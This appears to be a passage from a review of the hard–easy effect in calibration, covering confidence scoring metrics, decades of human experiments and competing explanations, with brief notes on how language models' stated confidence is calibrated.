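# The hard–easy effect in the calibration of people and language models

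## How confidence is scored against accuracy

The hard–easy effect is the tendency of judges to be too sure of their answers to hard questions and not sure enough of their answers to easy ones. In this literature, a judge is any person or model that answers a question and gives a probability that the answer is right. For decades the judges were mostly students, with some weather forecasters. They now include large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect there too. Psychologists have known about the effect in people since the 1970s but have never agreed on its cause. Much of the disagreement is about what the scores can measure, so this report explains the scores first.

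### Calibration and the overconfidence score

It takes a long record of outcomes to show that a judge's probabilities are wrong, since someone who says 70% and turns out to be mistaken may still have judged well. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example of a judge who assigns 70% to ten thousand independent statements, of which only 25 prove true. Something is wrong with those assessments, and the paper calls the quality they lack calibration. A judge is calibrated if, over the long run, the share of correct answers at each stated probability equals that probability. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. If only 70% are right, the judge is overconfident at that level, and if 95% are right, underconfident.

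The definition carries over to machines unchanged. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on the confidence of language models before and after they reason, writes it as

$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid p_i = p) = p,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model attaches to its answer to question $i$, and $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

Researchers usually draw calibration as a curve. They group many confidence reports on questions with known answers into ranges, such as 60% to 69%, and plot the proportion correct in each group against the group's average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the judge is calibrated and below it if the judge is overconfident. Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989), in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, drew such a curve for 62 people in Beijing, mostly psychology students, who answered questions such as whether potatoes grow best in cool or warm climates. When they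 said 70%, they were right 54.5% of the time. When they said 100%, which they did for nearly half of their answers, they were right about 83% of the time.

The overconfidence score is a single number, which is often more convenient than a curve. It is a judge's mean confidence minus their proportion correct, so a negative score means underconfidence. Mean confidence is the average probability the judge gives to their chosen answers over a set of questions. Proportion correct, or accuracy, is the share of those questions they answered correctly.

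Suppose one judge takes two tests of ten questions each, choosing between two answers every time, and only ever reports 60% or 80%.

| | Answers at 60% | Answers at 80% | Mean confidence | Proportion correct | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 7, of which 3 right | 3, of which 2 right | 66% | 50% | +16 points |
| Easy test | 3, of which 3 right | 7, of which 6 right | 74% | 90% | −16 points |
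| Both together | 10, of which 6 right | 10, of which 8 right | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The judge distinguished between the tests, giving 80% confidence more often on the easy one. But accuracy was 40 points higher on the easy test and confidence only 8 points higher, which is an example of the hard–easy effect.

The bottom row shows that this judge is perfectly calibrated over all twenty questions. Answers given 60% confidence were right 60% of the time, and answers given 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. Yet the judge would look overconfident to anyone who saw only the hard test and underconfident to anyone who saw only the easy one. People often confuse whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time with whether mean confidence matches accuracy on a particular set of questions. Yates and colleagues call the first calibration-in-the-small and the second calibration-in-the-large,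 and a judge can pass on one while failing on the other. For example, someone might say 60% five times and be right every time, then say 100% five times and be right three times. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the overconfidence score is zero, but neither stated probability matches how often those answers were right.

In most of the literature, the hard–easy effect concerns the match between mean confidence and accuracy, compared across sets of questions. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle defines the effect for whole tests and excludes calibration curves from his analysis, because a curve alone does not account for how many answers were given at each confidence level. He also shows that a judge whose probabilities are all exactly right can still produce the effect across tests, a result that belongs with the statistical explanations of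 the 1990s and 2000s.

Averaging over people can also hide miscalibration. Calibration is a property of an individual, but most published results pool a group because one person rarely answers enough questions to give stable figures. Yates and colleagues point out that if half of a group scores +15 points and the other half −15, the group's score is zero even though nobody in it is calibrated.

### Response formats

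The scores also depend on the judge's task. Most of the human research uses the half-range format, in which the judge chooses one of two answers and then states a confidence between 50% and 100%. In a typical item from Yates and colleagues, the judge decides whether London or New York is farther north. The scale starts at 50% because a judge who thinks the chosen answer is less than 50% likely should have picked the other one. The minimum is 25% with four options and 20% with five.

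In the 0–100% format, also called full-range, the judge gets a single statement or a pre-selected answer and says how likely it is to be true. The judge doesn't choose an answer, so the experimenter has to infer which one the judge favours. Under the convention Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, a reply above 50% counts as correct if the statement is true, and a reply below 50% counts as correct if it is false. Replies of exactly 50% count as half right, on the assumption that the judge would have guessed. A forecaster who gives rain a 10% chance on a day that stays dry is therefore counted as correct, with 90% confidence in no rain. Merkle and some others call this format No-Choice-100 and the half-range format Choice-50. An advantage of the full-range format is that the experimenter controls what share of the statements are true, whereas the share of correct answers in the half-range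 format depends partly on what the judge knows.

The half-range scale limits the possible overconfidence scores, as Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) explain in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. The score cannot be negative if a judge gets half the questions right or fewer, because mean confidence cannot fall below 50%. If the judge gets everything right, the score can range only from −50 points to zero. Error is therefore possible in only one direction at each extreme of difficulty, so random errors in reporting a sensible private opinion will push confidence up on the hardest questions and down on the easiest.

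Tests of language models mostly adapt these formats. For multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues ask the model to write a probability for every option. They rescale the probabilities if they do not add up to 1, and treat the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. The probability a model writes is its stated confidence, which can differ greatly from the probability it computes internally for the words of its answer.

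### Expected calibration error

Papers on machine learning seldom lead with the overconfidence score. Their usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE, which compresses the calibration curve into one number. The researcher sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence, called bins, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

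$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the proportion that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Michael and colleagues use ten equal bins and add an eleventh to isolate answers given with complete certainty (a probability of exactly 1).

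ECE uses the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it cannot distinguish the overconfidence seen on hard questions from the underconfidence seen on easy ones. On the hard test in the table, the seven answers at 60% confidence were right 43% of the time, a gap of 17 points, and the three at 80% were right 67% of the time, a gap of 13. The weighted average is 0.16. On the easy test, accuracy exceeded confidence by 40 points and 6 points, and the weighted average is again 0.16. When the two tests are pooled, the gaps cancel and ECE drops to zero. A judge can therefore score well on a benchmark that mixes hard and easy questions while being poorly calibrated on each kind.

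As early as 1976, Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the available summary measures, including a mean absolute discrepancy score from 1961 that looks like an early form of ECE, and complained that none of them could distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Michael and colleagues address this by reporting the overconfidence score alongside ECE. Another remedy is to average the signed gaps between accuracy and confidence instead of their absolute values, which *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes as expected signed calibration error. Bins that err in opposite directions can then cancel, so a score near zero may mean either good calibration or large errors that offset each other. If each bin's confidence is the average of the reports in it, this score equals accuracy minus mean confidence for the whole set, which is the overconfidence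 score with its sign reversed. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, instead split calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, so that neither can hide the other. They also note that ECE tends to overestimate the true error and that its value depends on how the researcher draws the bins.

A more basic problem arises when confidence barely varies. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports such a case in Qwen2-VL, a small model that answers questions about images. On clean images, its stated confidence fell into a single bin. ECE was low in most conditions because the model was confident and mostly right, but it jumped to 0.650 in one low-light condition. When stated confidence is nearly constant, ECE mainly measures how hard the pictures are. The paper therefore gives more weight to AUROC, a measure of discrimination.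 AUROC is the probability that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level. On clean images, the model's stated confidence scored 0.49 and its internal confidence scored 0.92 for the same answers. Calibration is separate from discrimination, so a good ECE is not evidence that a model's confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

### What counts as hard

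The hard–easy effect is a rise in a judge's overconfidence score as the questions get harder. On a graph with proportion correct on the horizontal axis and the overconfidence score on the vertical axis, each test is a point and the effect is a downward-sloping line. Juslin and colleagues measure the effect as the slope of that line. In the worked example, accuracy rises by 40 points and the overconfidence score falls by 32, a slope of −0.8, though Merkle warns that two tests are too few to establish a trend.

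Because the score is confidence minus accuracy, its slope against accuracy is the slope of confidence against accuracy, minus one. If the score's slope is zero, confidence rises point for point with accuracy. If it is −1, confidence does not change with accuracy, as with a model that gives 90% confidence for every answer. The slope can be negative without any underconfidence. For example, a judge who is 30 points overconfident on hard tests and 5 points overconfident on easy ones also shows the hard–easy effect.

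All this depends on deciding which questions are hard, which researchers can do in two ways. They can look at the results and call a question hard if most judges in the study got it wrong, as Lichtenstein and colleagues did when they divided a long test into easy and hard subsets. Or they can determine difficulty using information from outside the data they are analysing. Lichtenstein and colleagues also did this, because they worried that their sorting had created the pattern. They built a hard test and an easy test of 50 questions each from items they had used before, and gave them to two new groups.

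Most of the later disputes depend on how difficulty is defined. When the judge's own results define it, the same count of correct answers is used both to label the set as hard or easy and to calculate the overconfidence score. An unlucky run then makes the test look harder and the judge look more overconfident. For example, someone with a steady 70% chance on every question will get exactly five out of ten about 10% of the time and exactly nine about 12% of the time, so the two tests in the table could be equally difficult. Juslin and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating accuracy from one half of the questions and overconfidence from the other.

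Fixing difficulty in advance also has a weakness, because questions that people rate as hard can be easy for a language model, and vice versa. Michael and colleagues avoid ratings altogether with a test they call LifeEval. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. United States life tables give the actual probability for any guess, and difficulty is 1 minus the probability for the best possible guess. Guessing to within 20 years is easy for a man who has already reached 80, but guessing to within one year is very hard when only the person's sex is known. Because difficulty is calculated from the tables, a model's lucky guesses don't affect it. Difficulty rises as accuracy falls, so a positive coefficient in Michael and colleagues is the same finding as a negative slope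 in Juslin and colleagues.

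## The finding in people, 1960 to 1987

One of the earliest reports of the hard–easy effect comes from research on hearing. In an experiment Clarke published in 1960, five listeners heard words mixed with noise through headphones. Each time, they decided which of five words they had heard and chose one of five probability ranges to show their confidence. They had already taken twelve practice tests and scored their own results after each, so they had many chances to correct themselves. All the listeners looked well calibrated when Clarke averaged over the five words, but on individual words they tended to be overconfident when the word was hard to make out and underconfident when it was fairly clear.

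Hearing researchers didn't pursue this. They mainly wanted to know whether confidence ratings could replace yes-or-no answers in measuring how well people detect a signal, and for that purpose ratings in words worked as well as probabilities.

Oskamp found a similar pattern in 1962 with a very different task. He showed judges 200 personality-test profiles of men in a veterans' hospital and asked whether each man was a psychiatric or a medical patient. Half were psychiatric patients and half were medical patients. The judges were 28 psychology undergraduates, 23 trainee clinical psychologists and 21 experienced ones. All three groups were overconfident overall. The undergraduates, for example, were 78% confident and 70% correct. But on the easy profiles all three groups were underconfident, with 83% confidence and 87% accuracy. A statistical formula had already sorted the profiles by difficulty,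 so the judges' own mistakes did not determine which ones counted as easy. Lichtenstein and colleagues noted in their 1976 review that no other author they had read on the subject cited Oskamp.

*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) cites Nickerson and McGoldrick (1965) and Pitz (1974) alongside Clarke for the finding that people are most overconfident on the hardest tasks. Pitz gave 38 people twelve hard questions about the populations of countries, such as whether Brazil had more than 85 million people. A week before the final exam in his course, he also asked them easy questions about the grades they would get. The two calibration curves clearly diverged. However, questions about a student's own grade differ from questions about populations in more than difficulty, so the comparison is weak evidence that difficulty was the cause.

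### Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff took up that question in a 1977 paper of the same name. All of its experiments used the half-range format, and the two had already described most of them in the 1976 review.

Two of the tasks were close to impossible. In one, people looked at small sketches and decided whether a European or an Asian child had drawn each one. In the other, they studied stock market charts and predicted whether each stock would be up or down three weeks later. They got 53% right on the drawings and 47% on the stocks, about what guessing would give, and their confidence showed no sign of calibration.

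Two other groups studied ten handwriting samples, then judged whether a European or an American had written each of ten similar samples. Only one group saw labels giving the writer's origin on the study samples. That group got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the other, which got 51% right.

The main experiments used general-knowledge questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave a long test to 50 graduate students in psychology, then divided the students by score and the questions by difficulty. The better students were substantially underconfident on the easy questions, and the worse students were substantially overconfident on the hard ones. In the other two combinations, confidence was close to accuracy. The worse students were 82% confident and 85% correct on easy questions, and the better students were 71% confident and 69% correct on hard ones. A second sample, of undergraduates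 answering different questions, gave similar results.

To check their sorting, they built separate hard and easy tests and gave the hard one to 48 new people and the easy one to 45. The calibration curves nearly matched those for the hard and easy parts of the long test, so the first group's luck cannot have produced the whole pattern. The check is less informative about the choice of questions, because a question that misled most people the first time will probably mislead the next group too. Later critics stressed this problem.

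Two further comparisons tested whether expertise or intelligence improved calibration when accuracy was equal. In one, psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. They got 76% right on each set and were no better calibrated in their own field. In the other, Lichtenstein and colleagues matched 73 questions answered by graduate students with 73 that their usual volunteers had found equally difficult. The graduate students were at most slightly better calibrated. People who knew more were often better calibrated, but apparently only because they got more questions right.

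Over sixteen experiments and parts of experiments, the correlation between mean confidence and proportion correct was 0.91. The two rose together consistently, but a correlation doesn't measure how far each rose. Proportion correct ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Since no group's mean confidence was below 65%, the overconfidence score must have been at least 12 points on the children's drawings and 18 points on the stocks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that overconfidence changes to underconfidence at about 80% correct.

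### How often people are wrong when they are certain

In another study from 1977, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein looked only at answers that people had given with complete certainty. Those answers were right just 70% to 85% of the time, according to a textbook chapter on overconfidence, *From The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. To check that people had not misunderstood probabilities, the researchers ran a second experiment in which people gave odds instead, on questions that listed pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later cited this study as evidence that overconfidence does not depend on how people report their confidence.

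How often people are right when they are certain also depends on the questions, as two studies in the 1976 review show. Sieber (1974) asked 20 students to divide their probability among the four possible answers to each question in a classroom exam. In 77% of cases they put all of it on one answer, and that answer was right 98.7% of the time. Staël von Holstein (1972) had people forecast stock prices by dividing their probability among five ranges of movement. Only 40 of 7,896 forecasts put all of it on one range, and 12 of those 40 (30%) were right.

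### Experts on probability judgement

People may adjust too little for difficulty because nobody has told them about the problem. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this in their 1980 study by comparing eight people who knew the research well with 12 untrained people and 15 who had earlier received feedback training in calibration. The eight experts were Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, two of their research assistants and four other psychologists in the field.

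Each of the 35 people answered 500 questions that compared two numbers. They had to decide which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two historical events came first. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff assumed that a question is harder when the two numbers are closer together, so they called the half with the larger ratios easy and the other half hard. This avoided the exaggeration that comes from sorting questions by people's results, as they had done in 1977. As they expected, people did much better on the easy questions, with 81.4% correct compared with 57.8% on the hard ones.

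They then calculated a sensitivity ratio for each person,

$$\frac{\bar r_e - \bar r_h}{P_e - P_h},$$

where $\bar r$ is mean confidence, $P$ is proportion correct, and the subscripts stand for the easy and hard questions. The ideal ratio is 1, and subtracting 1 from a person's ratio gives their hard–easy slope.

| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Experts (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
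| Overconfidence score | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Sensitivity ratio | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Hard–easy slope | −0.63 | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| Estimated accuracy at which the score would be zero | 78% | 63% | 58% |

All eight experts were underconfident overall. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought the experts had been so determined to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. The experts rarely claimed certainty, and were right 97% of the time when they did. The untrained group claimed certainty for 22.4% of its answers and was right on 85% of those.

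The experts were also the most sensitive to difficulty. Only two of the untrained people and three of the trained ones had a higher ratio than the least sensitive expert. But the experts' confidence still rose by only 0.6 points for each point of accuracy, although they knew about the effect and two of them had designed the study. Eight experts is a small sample, but all 35 participants had a ratio below 1. This is stronger evidence than the 1977 experiments provided, because this study measured difficulty independently of anyone's answers.

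The researchers later described the result less favourably in *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on their research for the US Office of Naval Research. They wrote that the experts were no more sensitive to differences in their own knowledge than anyone else, since their calibration curves were just as flat as those of untrained people. But a calibration curve does not compare mean confidence across sets of questions, so the experts could do better on the ratio, as they did, without having steeper curves. The ratio is the more relevant measure for the hard–easy effect.

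Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that full sensitivity would be very hard to achieve. People answering a question can tell it is easy only by feeling sure of their answer, so they have no separate sense of difficulty to correct their confidence with. One sign of this is that when people in any of the three groups gave 50% confidence to an easy question, meaning a pure guess, they were right about 59% or 60% of the time.

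The crossover points also make it hard to tell who is well calibrated. The trained group had the best calibration in the study, but its overall accuracy of 67% was close to the 63% at which its score would be zero. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledged that these people might not have been better judges, but only lucky to get a test of about the right difficulty.

### What the 1982 review took as established

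Lichtenstein and colleagues updated their review in 1982. By then they saw overconfidence as the predominant pattern in people's judgements, and attributed it to people's relative insensitivity to how much they know. Perceptronics gives 65% accuracy at 80% confidence as a typical result. As confidence rises from 50% to 100%, accuracy might rise only from 50% to 80%.

The review also treated the dependence on difficulty as settled, which complicates the claim about overconfidence. Most experiments used moderately to very difficult questions, because researchers were less interested in confidence about easy ones. The hard–easy effect predicts overconfidence on such questions, so the typical figure partly reflects the researchers' choice of questions. If they had used questions that people got 90% right, underconfidence would have looked typical.

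An earlier study seemed to show that people are less overconfident about future events than about facts that somebody already knows, but its questions about the future were also easier. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1982) asked people to predict elections, sports results and other events of the coming month, and found almost no difference between their answers and earlier answers to factual questions of similar difficulty. In other experiments by the group, the pattern persisted even when people received long explanations of what calibration means, or sorted questions by how much they knew before giving any numbers.

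### Weather forecasters and bridge players

The main exceptions came from outside the laboratory. As early as 1906, Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, gave each of 1,951 weather predictions a number showing how sure he was. The predictions he considered almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, and those he considered doubtful 78.7% of the time. His numbers separated safer predictions from riskier ones, but they cannot be scored for calibration because they were not probabilities.

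Forecasters who gave actual probabilities were not always well calibrated. Eight professionals in Salt Lake City made 1,095 rain forecasts for a study in 1951, and their probabilities were mostly too high. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that this might be a form of hedging, since people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need. Results were much better by the late 1960s. The US Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts nationwide between April 1967 and March 1968. In one quarter of the data, which had more than 16,800 forecasts for each time period, the stated probabilities for the period immediately ahead differed from the frequency of rain by an average of only 3 percentage points. Murphy, who studied forecasters' probabilities, credited their growing experience with probabilities and the fact that they made these forecasts on the job.

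Keren (1987) found that expert bridge players were also well calibrated when they estimated the chance that a contract would succeed. A contract is a commitment, made during the bidding, to win a certain number of tricks. Players find out within minutes whether it has succeeded.

Forecasters and bridge players repeatedly judge the same kind of event and soon learn the outcome. Someone taking a general-knowledge test might go from the population of Las Vegas to the date of Magna Carta, and has little chance to learn from either. This is a plausible explanation for the difference in calibration, and it fits Oskamp's finding that experienced clinical psychologists were overconfident. Experience does not seem to be enough for good calibration if the cases vary a lot or the answers come late.

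But one group of students were well calibrated with no expertise in the subject and no practice with probabilities. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked 150 Israeli students for the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as whether he would meet Mao at least once. Over 1,921 judgements, their calibration curve stayed close to the diagonal, apart from a dip at 70% and errors at the two extremes. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not explain this result. The questions may simply have been near the difficulty at which overconfidence turns into underconfidence, as may also have been true for the trained group in 1980.

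The Weather Bureau's figures are harder to explain that way, because they cover forecasts of different difficulty. Rain is harder to predict further ahead, but the average error rose to only 5 percentage points for the most distant of the three periods, because the forecasters gave fewer high probabilities for the later periods. People in the laboratory made this adjustment only in part.

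## Explanations that place the cause in the judge, 1980 to 1996

In 1980, Ferrell and McGoey proposed that people adjust only partially because they turn a feeling of certainty into a number by a rule that stays the same when the questions get harder or easier. They borrowed the mathematics from signal-detection theory, which hearing and vision researchers use to describe how people decide whether a faint signal is present. In 1992, Griffin and Tversky placed the error earlier, in how people weigh evidence before they choose a number. Both accounts treat the effect as a real shortcoming of the judge, but they differ on how much it would help to tell people that a test is hard.

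### Cut-offs that stay in place

Ferrell (1995), in *A model for realism of confidence judgments*, sets out what he calls the decision-variable partition model. For a question with two possible answers, it works like this:

1. Each answer produces an inner impression of some strength. The correct answer produces the stronger impression on average, but both vary at random, so the wrong answer sometimes feels stronger.
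2. The judge chooses the answer with the stronger impression.
3. The judge takes the size of the difference between the two impressions as the evidence for that choice. A bigger difference means the choice is more likely to be right.
4. A set of cut-offs divides the possible differences into intervals, and each interval has its own confidence level. The smallest differences get 50%, the next smallest get 60%, and so on up to 100%.

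The judge can do all this without knowing how often a difference of a given size leads to the right answer. Working that out requires the answer key, which the experimenter has but a judge who gets no feedback doesn't.

Ferrell gives a numerical example with cut-offs at 0.35, 0.57, 0.74, 0.98 and 1.2 standard deviations, which fit one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1977 experiments. The judge says 70% when the difference falls between 0.57 and 0.74. If overall accuracy is 75%, the judge says 70% and is right on 6.77% of all questions, and says 70% and is wrong on 2.80%. Answers given 70% confidence are then right 70.7% of the time, so they are almost perfectly calibrated. But if the cut-offs stay the same while overall accuracy falls to 60%, those answers are right only 58% of the time. If overall accuracy rises to 90%, they are right 84% of the time.

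A constructed example shows what this does to the overconfidence score. Let the evidence on each question be a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation of 1. The judge is right when the number is positive and wrong when it is negative, but sees only its size, $x$. The probability of being right, given $x$, is

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\mu x}}.$$

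Accuracy is 75% when $\mu$ is about 0.67. Suppose the judge has learned the correct confidence for every $x$ at that difficulty, then uses the same confidence for each $x$ on a harder test and an easier one.

| | Hard test | Original test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Mean confidence | 72% | 75% | 82% |
| Overconfidence score | +12 points | 0 | −8 points |
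| Confidence when $x = 1$ | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| How often answers with $x = 1$ are right | 62% | 79% | 93% |

The judge is overconfident on the hard test and underconfident on the easy one, with a hard–easy slope of about −0.7. Mean confidence still rises with accuracy, because easy questions produce strong impressions more often. So people can seem to adjust partly for difficulty even when they don't adjust at all.

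Real people may do slightly better than the constructed judge. Between 58% and 81% accuracy, the range in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 study, the judge has a sensitivity ratio of about 0.21, whereas the untrained people in the study had 0.37. They may have moved their cut-offs a little, or the gap may come from variation in difficulty within each half of the test, which the example ignores.

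The model also explains why people in that study did better than chance on easy questions even when they gave 50% confidence. Even the weakest evidence slightly favours the right answer if the judge does better than chance overall. With Ferrell's cut-offs and 81% accuracy, answers given 50% confidence should be right 58% of the time, close to the 59% or 60% in the study.

### Evidence that the cut-offs don't move

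Ferrell's best test uses data from Keren (1988). People briefly saw a ring with a gap and said whether it was on the left or the right. They got 79% right when the gap was large and 67% right when it was smaller, and their calibration curve shifted towards overconfidence for the smaller gap. The two sizes came in random order, so people had no cue to use different cut-offs. Ferrell estimated the cut-offs separately for each size and found them similar. They ranged from 0.30 to 2.23 for the large gap and from 0.36 to 2.20 for the smaller one.

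The difference between the two sets was not statistically significant, but comparing five pairs of cut-offs could reveal only a large difference. Ferrell also admits that the fitted curves depart systematically from the data, probably because the evidence is not exactly normally distributed. Still, the width of the gap determined difficulty in this experiment, so a set of questions could not have counted as hard because of an unlucky run of answers.

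Keren's result also bears on a 1993 claim by Björkman, Juslin and Winman that the effect does not occur in sensory judgements. They thought people were underconfident in these judgements at every level of difficulty, and that confidence in knowledge needed a separate theory. Ferrell replied that their model was one part of his own, and that they had wrongly extended its prediction of underconfidence at the bottom of the scale to the whole scale. The model can produce anything from extreme overconfidence to extreme underconfidence, depending on where the cut-offs are placed.

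That flexibility is also a weakness, because the model does not specify where the cut-offs start, and saying that people fail to move them comes close to redescribing the hard–easy effect. Ferrell did show that the model can predict results it has not been fitted to. He estimated cut-offs from a randomly drawn set of questions comparing countries, taken from a study by Juslin, and applied them to a harder set that people had picked as if for a test. Using these cut-offs and only the harder set's accuracy of 63%, he predicted its calibration curve fairly well. But the model could not explain why people were well calibrated on the random set. Ferrell notes that good calibration is common on two-choice questions when accuracy is about 75%, however the questions are chosen, and says the reason is unclear.

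There is better evidence that people can move their cut-offs when they have a reason to. In signal-detection experiments, they do so when the rewards change, when signals become more frequent, or even when the experimenter just asks them to be stricter. Ferrell also cites a training study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people judged the areas of irregular shapes. After one session of 200 judgements, followed by feedback on calibration, poorly calibrated people became well calibrated. They never learned the right answers and their accuracy did not improve, so under the model they must have changed their cut-offs.

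However, this kind of training doesn't seem to make people more sensitive to difficulty. In the 1980 comparison, the trained group was less confident than the untrained group, but its sensitivity ratio was no higher (0.30 against 0.37). This is roughly what one would expect if training had moved all the cut-offs outwards once and they had then stayed fixed.

### Strength and weight

Griffin and Tversky's explanation distinguishes the strength of evidence from its weight. In a letter of recommendation, for example, strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and weight is how credible the writer is. They thought that people give a lot of attention to strength and too little to weight. If so, people should be overconfident when strength is high and weight is low, and underconfident when strength is low and weight is high.

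An early version of their paper appears in Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), a report to the US Air Force. In the main experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five. They did not know which side it favoured. They saw the results of various numbers of spins, always with more heads than tails, and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. In this task, strength is the margin of heads over tails as a share of all spins, and weight is the number of spins. If $h$ is the number of heads, $t$ the number of tails and $n$ the total, probability theory gives

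$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{favours heads})}{\Pr(\text{favours tails})} = n \times \frac{h-t}{n} \times \log\frac{0.6}{0.4}.$$

Strength and weight should therefore matter equally, and only the surplus of heads affects the answer. Four of the twelve samples had the same surplus, five heads:

| Sample | Share of heads | Correct probability | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 5 spins | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
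| 7 heads in 9 spins | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 11 heads in 17 spins | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 heads in 33 spins | 58% | 88% | 60% |

The students' confidence was close to the share of heads, as if they had hardly considered the number of spins. In a regression on all twelve samples, strength had a coefficient of 1.0 and weight only 0.17.

The coin results resolve an apparent contradiction in earlier research. In the 1960s, Edwards found that people were too cautious in drawing conclusions from data, but in 1971 Tversky and Kahneman found that even people trained in statistics were too bold. Tversky points out that Edwards used large samples with moderate margins, while the 1971 study concerned fairly strong effects in small samples. People who neglect sample size would make both errors.

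But the four samples in the table are equally difficult, since someone who answers "heads" has the same 88% chance of being right each time. The students were slightly overconfident on one and 28 points underconfident on another. Neglect of weight therefore produces a hard–easy effect only if hard questions tend to come with striking but flimsy evidence and easy questions with solid evidence.

Another experiment comes closer to the hard–easy effect. Fifty students had to decide which of two types a foreign coin belonged to, after seeing 7 to 10 heads in 12 spins. In the hard version, one type landed on heads 60% of the time and the other 50%, so the types were hard to tell apart. In the easy version, the figures were 60% and 25%. Averaged over the four samples, the correct probability of the 60% type was about 68% in the hard version and 98% in the easy one. The students' median answers averaged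 70% and 76%. The students were close to calibrated on the hard version and 22 points underconfident on the easy one, giving a slope of about −0.8.

Griffin and Tversky concluded that people judge how well the evidence fits the hypothesis they have in mind and pay little attention to how badly it fits the alternative. For example, seven heads in 12 spins seems to give only modest support to the hypothesis that a coin lands on heads 60% of the time, but the same result would be very surprising from a coin that lands on heads 25% of the time.

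### From coins to ordinary questions

The distinction is harder to apply outside the laboratory, where the weight of evidence can't be measured by counting spins. Griffin and Tversky began with predictions about oneself and others. Students who had interviewed a stranger for five minutes predicted how that person would play a series of games in which each player could cooperate or compete. They were 83% confident and 68% correct. When they predicted their own play, they were 84% confident and 81% correct. Their confidence was almost the same although they had far more evidence about themselves, which fits the idea that people neglect weight.

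The published paper, *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992), adds an experiment on general knowledge. People compared pairs of US states on population, voting rates and the share of residents who had finished high school. They got 68% right on population, 51% on voting and just under 50% on education. Their mean confidence was about 75%, 60% and 66% respectively. The population questions were the easiest and showed the least overconfidence, as the hard–easy effect predicts. But people were about 16 points overconfident on education and only about 9 on voting, although the two were almost equally hard. Griffin and Tversky attribute this difference to people's vivid impressions of how educated different states are, which they say are a poor guide to graduation rates.

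This result is hard to explain with a simple version of the fixed cut-off model, in which accuracy alone determines overconfidence once the cut-offs are set. Ferrell could reply that people use different cut-offs for different subjects. He suggests something close to this, that people may treat knowledge questions as easier than sensory ones and so set laxer cut-offs for them. But he would then need to say in advance which subjects get lax cut-offs. Griffin and Tversky have a similar problem, because they have no independent measure of how strong or weighty someone's impression of a state is.

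Tversky (1992) claims in his final report on the project, also titled *Decision Under Conflict*, that the account can explain the effect of difficulty on overconfidence. The coin experiments support this possibility, but they don't show that general-knowledge questions, as researchers usually choose them, have the combination of strength and weight that the account requires.

Other explanations that place the cause in the judge account less well for results on easy questions. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), for example, suggested that people search their memories selectively for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen. This would explain overconfidence. To explain underconfidence on easy questions as well, the search would have to turn against the chosen answer once accuracy passes 75%, and Juslin and colleagues question whether it does.

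### The exchange of 1996 and 1998

Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell compared the competing explanations in *The Hard–Easy Effect in Subjective Probability Calibration* (1996) and favoured Ferrell's, that people do not adjust their cut-offs enough when difficulty changes. Juslin and colleagues list this paper and Griffin and Tversky's among several that found overconfidence on difficult questions and took this as evidence against the view that overconfidence comes from how researchers select questions.

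Juslin, Olsson and Winman replied in 1998, objecting in part that chance error in measuring accuracy also distorts the overconfidence score. They expected this error to be large because a researcher can easily pick, by chance, too many questions on which people's usual reasoning fails.

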